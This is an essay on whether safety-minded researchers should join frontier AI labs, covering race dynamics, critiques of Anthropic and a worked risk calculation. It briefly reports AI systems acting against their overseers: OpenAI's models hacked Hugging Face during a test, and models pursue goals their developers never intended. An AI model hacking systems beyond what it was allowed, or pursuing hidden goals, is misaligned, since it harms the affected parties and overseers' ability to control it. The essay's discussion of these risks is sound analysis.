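Founders of AI labs have used this reasoning, or something close to it, several times. DeepMind began in London in 2010 with the mission to "solve intelligence", and its early investors included Musk and Jaan Tallinn, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Google bought the company in 2014. Altman made most of the "better us than them" argument in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

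In emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. But OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for researchers from its first day. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February, founding staff who had been offered $175,000 were earning $275,000. Musk called for "a high sense of urgency" and warned that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

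Five years later the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI, partly over trust. Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, started xAI in 2023. According to Hagy (2023), both men thought AI could wipe out humanity and were therefore racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, left in May 2024 and set up Safe Superintelligence, which raised more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025).

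Each new lab gave worried people somewhere else to work, but DeepMind kept going after OpenAI appeared, and OpenAI kept going after Anthropic did. Founders' early intentions also did not reliably predict how careful their labs would be. Altman proposed OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, but Anthropic's founders later left it, and xAI received an F in the 2026 safety index. This is a problem for anyone relying on the premise that developers differ in care, because the careful lab has to stay careful until dangerous systems arrive, under more commercial pressure than it has ever faced.

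The history does not show that every founder was wrong. Without OpenAI, Google might have reached powerful AI with no serious competitor and nobody outside the company able to judge its work. It might also have gone more slowly, and there is no way to find out. The cases are also not independent. Musk backed DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and founded xAI, while Tallinn put early money into both DeepMind and Anthropic. A small circle of people with similar fears and similar confidence in themselves could have produced most of the pattern. Some of them surely also wanted wealth or a chance to do exciting research. Looking only at the labs that exist also leaves out people who considered the same argument and decided not to found one.

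### What if everyone reasons this way?

Critics see the founding of so many labs as a prisoner's dilemma over whether to enter the race. Suppose two groups of researchers are each considering starting a lab, and each thinks it would be more careful than the other. Both would most prefer that nobody build dangerous AI. But each reasons that if the other group starts a lab, the world will need a careful competitor, and that if the other group doesn't, someone else eventually will. So both start labs and end up in the race they wanted to avoid.

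The critics add that neither group should treat the other's choice as fixed. An argument that convinces one group of clever, worried people will probably convince others who think like them. A founder who accepts it is in effect choosing a policy for everyone who reasons as he does, and he should want them all to stay out.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent years writing about AI risk before joining Anthropic, accepts that the race may resemble a prisoner's dilemma but denies that this obliges Anthropic to quit. Some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would refuse to join even a coordinated halt. Their decisions do not depend on the kind of reasoning that Anthropic's people use, so Anthropic cannot change what they do by reasoning differently. A policy of staying out would then remove the careful developers from the race and leave the others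 in it.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the race would end if every worried person stayed out of it. It is less effective against the milder claim that the race would be slower with fewer strong labs. It also depends on knowing who would race ahead regardless, which is hard to judge from outside. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek who might look like such a competitor from San Francisco. Liu writes that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He chose DeepSeek partly because he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu does not speak for DeepSeek's managers, but his reasons nearly mirror those that lead people to join Anthropic, and they would weaken if the American labs slowed down.

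Carlsmith does not think his reply justifies Anthropic building whatever it likes. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might do it instead. He therefore supports a global agreement to hold back, and thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own.

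Amodei considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so his case for building AI does not rest only on rivals. He expects great benefits from AI and believes people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If every other developer credibly agreed to halt, he would still want to continue at a slower pace, but Carlsmith would no longer have his justification for building superintelligence.

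## The case that careful labs have sped up the race

Carlsmith justifies building superintelligence by arguing that someone else might do it instead. Some critics reply that Anthropic's founders helped bring those rivals into the race. Others think that no lab can make superintelligence safe, or do not trust Anthropic to stay careful. People often make these criticisms together, but any one could be right even if the others are wrong.

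### Did Anthropic's founders start the race?

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, argues that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development twice, first by making OpenAI's GPT models far larger and then by starting a company to compete with OpenAI. Ellen thinks each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing the founders did afterwards could make up for it.

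His account of the first step draws heavily on a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams was working on a safety project that trained AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later helped make ChatGPT usable. The team had taught a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on something that could hold a conversation about human values. He needed a better language model for that, which became a reason to build bigger ones.

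Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver. At the time, a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach, but Amodei wanted OpenAI to get well ahead and then hold the model back while it worked on safety. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

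OpenAI shared the work behind this lead. In January 2020 Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues published their research on scaling laws, which let every other lab estimate what it would gain from more chips and data. OpenAI also published a description of GPT-3 and in June 2020 began selling access to it, sooner than Amodei had wanted. DeepMind then moved more resources into language models. At Google, the research chief Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. The company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later, and Meta's leaders also waited.

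Ellen cites Google's slowness to dispute the claim that someone would have built large language models anyway. He argues that Google probably would not have gone first, since it had the money, the chips and the underlying invention and still hesitated after seeing GPT-3. He guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, and he thinks Amodei's group removed most of the obstacles.

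That is decent evidence that OpenAI sped up the race, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's founders in particular did. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all backed the plan to scale, so OpenAI might have trained something similar a year or two later without Amodei. And it was ChatGPT that changed Google's mind. When OpenAI released it, Anthropic's founders had been gone for almost two years and were holding back a chatbot of their own.

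Delaying ChatGPT by a few years would also not have delayed dangerous AI by as much. Suppose nobody had trained a model like GPT-3 until 2023. Chips would have become faster and cheaper by then, so a company that liked its first results could have trained several generations of model in a year. Dangerous AI might have arrived only six months later, leaving people much less time to get used to the weaker models before it. This is the worry about *capability overhang*, in which progress held back now could arrive in a sudden jump later.

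Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and was later a trustee of Anthropic, came to think the overhang was real. He guessed that reducing it was worth more than all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

Ellen answers that the supply of chips is not fixed. Large models led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips, so scaling early used up some of the overhang but also helped create more. He adds that the most reckless company could defend itself with the overhang argument. His point about supply is a good one, because without GPT-3 and ChatGPT there would probably have been fewer AI chips in 2023, and any sudden jump would have been smaller than in the example.

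Ellen's evidence on the second step, founding Anthropic, is weaker. In 2023 the company told investors that it planned to spend a billion dollars over eighteen months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Ellen also lists features that Claude had before ChatGPT, but he concedes that none was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI in its releases. By then ChatGPT had already drawn Google and Meta into heavy spending, so one more competitor probably changed their plans less than it would have in 2020. Anthropic has since grown from a minor competitor into one of the leaders, so its effect on rivals today could be much larger than anything Ellen describes.

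An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee did not have time to go through the claims one by one, so the reply is mainly evidence that someone with inside knowledge disagrees.

### The view that pushing the frontier was good

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe accept that Anthropic has sped up progress and think the world is better for it. They argue mainly that it matters who does the work. If twenty of the hundred people training a lab's most powerful model worried about catastrophe and resigned on principle, the lab might replace eighteen of them with engineers who don't worry. The team would then work perhaps 2% more slowly, but when the model did something strange during training, the person watching it would be less likely to ask for the run to stop.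 People who make this argument think the small delay isn't worth losing those twenty.

They also tend to expect AI to improve gradually, without a sudden leap to superintelligence. If so, releasing GPT-3 and GPT-4 sooner gave everyone an earlier look at the technology while it was still too weak to do much damage. Researchers could study real models, and governments had more warning.

How convincing this argument is depends on what safety researchers would have done with the extra time. If safety methods improve mainly through work on the latest models, little is lost when those models arrive early. But if alignment needs twenty years of theory that nobody has yet worked out, losing three of those years is serious, and having more conscientious staff at the labs does not make up for it.

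The argument about who does the work also requires worried employees to have some influence. One former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier. He also thinks it has sometimes been good that its leaders resisted pressure from safety-minded staff, whose strong opinions can be arbitrary. He may be right on both counts, but employees' worries matter less the more easily leaders can ignore them.

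### If no developer is careful enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares is its president. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes the book as largely Soares's attempt to adapt Yudkowsky's polarising style for a popular audience. Soares also argued for stopping superintelligence in *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention.

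Their reasoning starts from how developers make modern AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well on the examples its developers give it, but the developers don't write its goals themselves, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. In a loosely similar way, evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because it had calories, and their descendants invented sweeteners with none. If a superintelligence's goals similarly differed from those its developers intended, it could pursue them whether people liked it or not, and nobody would get a second attempt at getting its goals right.

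If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, a developer's care hardly matters. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin asks a defender of Anthropic what good it does if the company builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. In the worked example's formula, *d* is the share of the risk that disappears when the careful lab is first. On this view *d* is zero, so the careful lab cannot justify any acceleration.

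The view that only a worldwide halt can prevent a catastrophe matters even to someone who gives it even odds. If it is correct, the risk is 80% whichever lab leads. If it is wrong, the risks are the earlier ones, 30% with another developer first and 15% with the careful lab first. Averaging the two cases gives 55% with another developer first and 47.5% with the careful lab first. If the careful lab again has a one-in-three chance of being first, the total risk is 52.5%. The careful lab still helps, but a relative rise of about 5% in everyone's risk would cancel the gain, compared with 20% in the original example, so it would take only about a quarter as much acceleration to do so.

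Critics who hold this view also think a careful lab can do harm by making AI development look respectable. For example, a senator deciding whether to support a ban on superintelligence might hear from campaigners that nobody can control it. She might then hear from people at Anthropic who are plainly intelligent and also frightened, but who ask for testing rules and permission to continue. She might conclude that there is a responsible middle way and vote for the testing rules. If every lab had been run by people who dismissed the danger, she might have voted for the ban.

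Ellen makes a similar complaint about GPT-3. He argues that if people who openly wanted to go as fast as possible had scaled it, safety researchers would at least have known how to respond. Instead, the researchers' friends scaled it, which made it hard to know whether to help or object.

The story about the senator is plausible, but neither Ellen nor Samin offers an example of a ban that failed because Anthropic made AI development look responsible. Anthropic's staff could also have the opposite effect on her. A senator who has ignored campaigners for ten years may listen when someone who builds the technology says they are frightened of it.

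The best reply to the larger argument is that nobody knows whether alignment is as hard as Soares and Yudkowsky believe. Developers may be able to find and correct many faults in weaker systems before any system is powerful enough to resist correction, in which case their care matters a good deal. This is a reason to give Soares and Yudkowsky's view lower odds, but even a fairly low chance that they are right reduces how much acceleration a careful lab can justify.

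### Can recruits rely on the lab's assurances?

Samin also argues, separately and without assuming that alignment is hopeless, that Anthropic's leaders have given assurances that comforted staff, investors and safety advocates, then dropped or reinterpreted those assurances when they became inconvenient. If he is right, people have joined and strengthened Anthropic because they expected, perhaps wrongly, that it would behave differently from other labs at the critical moment.

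Samin's best-known example is a promise not to push the frontier. Some early supporters believed Anthropic had made it, but some employees say the company never did. Another example is Anthropic's statement, in a 2023 essay, that it should act as though alignment might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence that it was not. Samin asks how Anthropic would discover that alignment was extremely hard, who would decide, and what the company would then do. He found no public answer. Amodei said in July 2025 that he saw no evidence that developers would be unable to control the technology. His call in September 2026 to slow the whole field partly answers Samin's complaint, but in it he did not say what finding would make Anthropic stop.

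Samin also points to Anthropic's lobbying. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The state could have sued a company over inadequate precautions without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic opposed the bill in that form and asked legislators to rely on penalties after harm occurred, arguing that the field was too young for fixed standards. It mildly supported an amended version, which the governor vetoed.

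Anthropic's argument about standards was reasonable for an ordinary new industry, but it is harder to reconcile with the company's own worst case, in which there might be no recovery from the first disaster. However, Anthropic later supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, so it has not always lobbied against regulation.

According to Samin, Anthropic also put confidential terms in severance agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it, and dropped them only after a public row over similar terms at OpenAI. This matters to recruits because former employees are among the few people who can tell them whether the company keeps its word.

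Karpf shares some of these doubts, though he believes that Amodei's concern is genuine. He thinks the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock market listing. He expects Anthropic to revise its pacing proposals whenever they get in its way.

Defenders can point to the staff as a safeguard. The employee who disputed Ellen's facts keeps a written list of things that would make them quit, including a severe or deliberate violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about that policy, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. A company full of people with such lists would risk many resignations if it broke its word.

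A company can often change a promise without breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly revised its policy and removed the commitment to hold back unsafe models. An employee who had written "I'll leave if they violate the policy" would have had trouble deciding whether this was a violation or an honest change of mind. Samin asks staff to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave, and an alignment researcher with a job offer could do that before she signs. "If they release a model that fails this test" would be a better entry than "if they stop being careful".

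Samin's evidence is about trust and does not by itself show that Anthropic has sped up anyone else. It matters to the race because Anthropic's recruits speed up AI now on the expectation that the company will be careful later. If Anthropic is no more careful than other labs by the time AI is dangerous, its recruits will have sped up AI without the expected benefit.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

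Jacob Coxon, the researcher who joined the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities by predicting enormous amounts of data. This is capabilities work, which drives the race. Anthropic's reputation for safety had attracted him, so it had brought the company a researcher who worked to make Claude more powerful.

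Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no one else would act responsibly. This is the "better us than them" argument, and Coxon was leaving because of it. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions.

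*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher thought the safety work was too weak for the pressure on it and objected to private companies deciding alone to build such systems. He told the reporter of Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

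Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees receive their first shares after six. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of gambling with people's lives too, which was unlikely to raise its value. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, and four months is not long to get to know a company of thousands.

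Several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

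Hubinger's statement supports the critics on one important point, that even the careful lab does not know how to make superintelligence safe. But he does not go as far as Soares and Yudkowsky, since he evidently thinks there is still enough of a chance for his work to be worth doing. Their estimates are hard to compare directly because his covers only ten years, while theirs applies whenever someone builds superintelligence.

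Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that senior people at AI companies tend to worry more about extinction than junior ones do. He thought commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies going. If Marks is right, worried people already hold many of the senior posts and the labs are racing anyway, which is a problem for the argument that worried people should fill the labs.

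Amodei said in a CNN interview that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei wrote in an essay on pacing, published the day before the interview, that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon complained that the race puts safety and speed in tension nearly all the time.

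Other journalists were less impressed. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not told anyone what to do about the danger. Coxon did suggest the ban, but most readers were still left not knowing what to do. Gizmodo called the announcement "not-at-all breaking news" and noted that Coxon said he was revealing no secrets.

More than 100 million people saw the post within days. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post got about 6 million views. Lichtenberg argues that the difference is weak evidence of who was more credible, because public opinion had already turned against data centres and people tend to believe claims they keep hearing. paddo gives more weight to the replies from Coxon's colleagues, which made the post closer to a confession than one man's accusation.

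Senator Ted Cruz responded by calling the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Their reactions are some evidence against the idea that careful labs mainly make AI look respectable, since the alarm came from Anthropic's own staff. But Sanders was already drafting his bill, and the episode began when someone left the lab.

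Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon was sincere but wrong about where AI is heading. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He expects AI to help with its own development but to remain limited by human bottlenecks and its own lack of intuition and creativity. He says people at the frontier labs are too confident about what comes next because they have often been right about AI before, and that many of them work in an atmosphere of "religious energy".

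If Lambert is right, reaching the next level of capability a few months early does far less harm than the critics fear. He still shares one of their concerns. After OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test earlier in 2026, he noted that OpenAI had in some cases taken weeks to find out what its models were doing. He blamed this partly on frantic competition between labs, and expected the financial pressure on them to weaken any new caution.

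## Judging one job separately from the company

Evan Hubinger kept working at Anthropic after saying that Coxon was right about the company. His position is consistent if a person can do good at a company whose overall effect is bad, or at least unknown. Anyone who worries about the race and still takes a safety job at a lab needs some version of this view.

When he joined Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith argued at length for judging a job separately from the company. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is unusual for an explanation of a career move because much of it describes what is wrong with the new employer.

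### Carlsmith's case for taking the job

His new job was to help design Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants Claude to have. He raises the objection that anyone can write "do not take over the world", and that the hard part is building an AI that obeys. He has some sympathy with this but expects the wording to matter too, because an AI could follow a badly written instruction exactly and cause a disaster. He also thought he was especially well placed to help.

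Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". Labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as giving credible evidence of danger, and he expects Anthropic to do more of them than most. He guesses that this work outweighs its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he pictures it without Anthropic, but he adds that this test can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would then be working elsewhere and some of them might be doing more good there.

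He still thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of technology Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's future, and says that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important part in it. One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

Carlsmith says Anthropic's overall effect is not "a decisive crux" for him. He knows people who work on AI safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. He thinks the same about Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic.

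He does accept that a harmful employer creates a presumption against the job. By default, he says, a new employee is a "multiplier/strengthener" of whatever the institution is already doing. An accountant who joins a tobacco company makes it slightly better at selling cigarettes, even if she opposes smoking, but a chemist who persuades the same company to remove a poisonous additive may save lives. A safety hire at a harmful lab should be able to explain, as the chemist can, how her work differs from the company's usual effect.

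The essay is less convincing on two other points. Carlsmith notes that a job could have good consequences and still be wrong to take, but his reply rests mainly on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows are acting rightly. He also declines to explain what else he might have done. One critic suggested that he could have worked as a lobbyist or diplomat for a treaty to restrain every lab. Carlsmith makes a good case that some jobs at a harmful company are worth taking, but he doesn't show whether this one was the best use of his time. He isn't sure himself, and says that if he leaves, the most likely reason is that he found better work elsewhere.

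### If someone else would take the job

*Replaceability* is how closely the next-best candidate would match the work of the person hired. Suppose the alignment researcher with the Anthropic offer would find ten serious faults in Claude over three years, and the runner-up would find eight. If she accepts, Anthropic finds two more faults than it would have without her. The same reasoning applies to harm. If both candidates would speed up Claude's development by about the same amount, her refusal slows it very little.

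People sometimes excuse taking a harmful job by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, thinks this excuse is weak. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) points out that a job offer is evidence that the lab expects the candidate to do the work better than the next person. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit means that more work gets done. And under common-sense morality, people shouldn't do harmful work even if somebody else would.

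The point about talent applies best to a lab that hires everyone who is good enough. Anthropic's rapid growth suggests it comes close to this. If an excellent engineer turns it down, it probably would have hired the next-best candidates anyway, so it ends up with one fewer engineer.

Safety researchers may be easier to replace than engineers who make models more powerful. Bilal Chughtai wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025) shortly before joining a safety team at a frontier lab. He thought that many more people wanted these jobs than the labs had room for, and that the next-best hire might be nearly as good. If so, a safety researcher adds only the difference between her work and the runner-up's, while the engineer adds almost all of his effect on speed.

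The runner-up might also be just as skilled but less worried. Chughtai would much rather have labs full of people who care about the outcome than "status-climbing individuals".

A few people are almost irreplaceable. OpenAI's first GPT model came from a small group around the researcher Alec Radford, when few others were pursuing the idea. If Radford had worked on something else, another group might have had the same idea a month later, or not for years. Most recruits will never matter that much, but nobody can identify the exceptions in advance.

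### Which jobs speed up the race?

According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. It counts jobs in sales, fundraising, communications and human resources among these, as well as engineering. It recommends avoiding these jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about making them more powerful.

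Among technical jobs, it thought pretraining, Coxon's old field, probably sped up progress the most, because so much of that progress had come from training larger models on more data. It thought work done after pretraining, such as adapting a finished model for customers, contributed less. Product work of this kind speeds up the race mainly by bringing in money for chips.

That ranking is now out of date. In September 2024, a month after the update, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned to reason through problems at length by practising on them after pretraining. Other labs then invested heavily in the same method. Someone who took a post-training job in 2024 because it seemed less likely to speed up progress might have been doing work central to that progress a year later.

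Alignment research can also speed up the race by making models more useful. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall, but admits that experts disagree about which research has done so. People who test models for dangerous abilities probably speed up the race less, and their results can delay a launch. Security staff may even slow the race, because a rival that can't steal a model has to train its own. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models is useful however irresponsible the company is.

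Policy jobs vary the most in their effects, even when the job title is the same. A policy employee could slow every lab at once by helping to pass a strong testing law, or undo years of other people's safety work by weakening it. 80,000 Hours thinks policy staff often do useful work, but notes the conflict of interest when companies shape the rules for themselves and their competitors.

A person's work can also change after she joins. Before Anthropic launched its Opus model in 2024, Nick Joseph, then its head of training, asked Perez for help with an urgent research project, and Perez and most of his safety team spent two weeks on it. Joseph told the story because the safety team's willingness to help had reassured him that he was "maybe not doing evil". A critic of the race would instead note that Perez, one of the researchers Carlsmith names as doing good at Anthropic, had also helped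 it ship a more powerful model.

Two weeks is a small part of a career, but *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that managers can order safety staff to do work they didn't sign up for, and fire them if they refuse. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try other roles. Before accepting, the alignment researcher could ask how often her future team has helped with launches.

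### A sum for one hire

The earlier example gave a 15% risk of catastrophe if the careful lab is first and 30% if another lab is. Suppose a new hire raises the careful lab's chance of being first by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. The total risk then falls by

0.0001 × (30% − 15%) = 0.0015 percentage points.

Suppose also that delaying dangerous AI by a year would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, because researchers and governments would make some use of the time. The amount of acceleration that cancels the hire's benefit is

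0.0015 ÷ 2 = 0.00075 years, or about six and a half hours.

An exceptional engineer could easily exceed that. If his ideas spread to every lab and make the whole field 0.1% faster for two years, dangerous AI arrives about 17.5 hours sooner. That adds 0.004 points of risk, more than twice what he removes by helping the careful lab get there first.

Suppose the alignment researcher has exactly the same effects on the race, but her research also produces a method that removes one-thousandth of the danger from the system of any lab that uses it. If only the careful lab uses the method, that lab's 15% risk falls by 0.015 percentage points. The lab has a one-in-three chance of being first, so the total risk falls by 0.005 points. If every lab uses the method, the total risk of 25% falls by one-thousandth, or 0.025 points.

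| Effect of the hire | Change in total risk (percentage points) | Equivalent change in arrival date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful lab is likelier to be first | −0.0015 | 6.6 hours later |
| Only the careful lab uses her method | −0.005 | 22 hours later |
| Every lab uses her method | −0.025 | 4.6 days later |
| Whole field is 0.1% faster for two years | +0.004 | 17.5 hours earlier |

If every lab uses her method, she removes 0.0265 points of risk and adds 0.004, so she does more than six times as much good as harm. Nearly all of the good comes from her research, so her case for joining would be almost as strong if she didn't care which lab won.

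Replaceability changes the balance of good and harm only if it reduces some effects more than others. If the runner-up would have had four-fifths of every effect in the table, each number shrinks to a fifth and she still does far more good than harm. But the job looks much less attractive if the runner-up would have discovered the same method and sped up the field less.

She might also stop doing useful safety work. The executive director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, predicted that at most one in ten researchers who joined a lab to make it safer would keep that purpose. If she has a one-in-ten chance of producing the method, her expected contribution falls to 0.0025 points. The 0.0015 brings the total to 0.004, which the acceleration cancels exactly. Another commenter thought one in ten was much too low, because quite a few people who took well-paid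 jobs to donate their earnings had kept their values. Neither had data on people at AI labs.

The value of a year's delay is just as uncertain. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allowed ten years of extensive safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody made a dedicated effort. Spreading that 68-point gap over ten years gives nearly 7 points a year. That is probably too high for an ordinary year's delay, since much of the gap comes from the extra effort and cooperation. But at 7 points a year, the researcher would do only about twice as much good as harm, and a year may be worth more at some stages of AI development than at others.

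The sum also leaves out how rivals respond. If OpenAI speeds up to match Anthropic, Anthropic's chance of being first goes back to where it was, but dangerous AI still arrives sooner. For someone who agrees with Soares that no lab can make superintelligence safe, the first three rows of the table are zero, leaving only the acceleration.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks this last disagreement causes much of the argument about working at labs. In a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Your Biggest Lever*, he said that people who expect alignment research to fail see an indefinite pause as the only option, while those who think humanity will probably get through, but want to improve the odds, are much keener on joining a lab.

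Todd's short answer was still "it's complicated". He called the labs some of the best places for technical safety research, partly because staff there can put ideas into practice. But he also thought it suspiciously convenient when someone concludes that the most useful job in the world is at a famous company that pays extremely well, and he wanted anyone who reaches that conclusion to have a concrete plan. 80,000 Hours discloses that it has ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

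### Safety talent in one place

If the alignment researcher joins Anthropic, she joins the lab that already attracts the most people like her. Carlsmith thinks this concentration is a real problem because people who work together may come to think alike, and their friends elsewhere may become reluctant to criticise the company. If Anthropic then makes a serious mistake, much of the field makes it too. He joined anyway because he thought his particular job was notably better at Anthropic, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on the rest.

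She might make more difference at a less careful company. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the damage from misbehaving AI, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from a careless developer. They could take easy precautions that nobody else there had taken. By the same reasoning, the first ten safety researchers at a lab matter more than the next ten, and Anthropic made those first hires years ago.

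But Todd said that people tend to last only a couple of years at a company they think is reckless, and that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left. A careless company could also keep its ten safety researchers away from the projects that most needed checking. So the company where she could in theory do the most good may be one where she would achieve little before resigning.

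Organisations outside the labs are short of people too. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had about 30 promising projects in May 2026 but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, according to Qureshi (2026). At that rate, finishing them would take roughly four to eight years, and the models would have changed completely by then. Many organisations also lacked people to manage staff and accounts, explain the risks to the public or work on policy. If few able people apply to METR and hundreds apply to Anthropic's safety teams, she may be far harder to replace at METR.

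Outside researchers can also publicly challenge a lab's claim that its model is safe, which is difficult for the lab's employees. Their ideas can reach the labs even if they don't work there. Redwood pioneered AI control, a set of methods for keeping an AI from doing serious damage even if it is trying to, and the labs later adopted it. But an outsider has to persuade people at a lab to use her work, and could lose valuable months doing so.

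80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people already at frontier labs that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. In the others, Jade Leung left and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left and founded a research group that forecasts AI. For Leung and Kokotajlo, working at a lab was partly preparation for useful work outside it.

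### Shares and public speech

Labs pay many of their staff partly in shares, which gives safety researchers a financial interest in the launches they are supposed to question. Suppose the alignment researcher holds $2 million of Anthropic shares and sees a worrying result a week before a launch. She expects a three-month delay to cut the share price by 10%, which would cost her $200,000. Even if she is honest, that could make her slightly too ready to believe the test was faulty.

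When a critic asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real but said he would take them for now. He cited the money he could donate, his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later jobs. He promised to keep reconsidering, but his answer does not remove the conflict.

An Anthropic employee in the discussion said he had hardly ever thought about the value of his shares when arguing for something commercially costly. He thought his friends, his status and the pleasure of knowing things outsiders don't biased him far more. Another participant replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both points seem right, and giving up the shares would remove only one source of bias.

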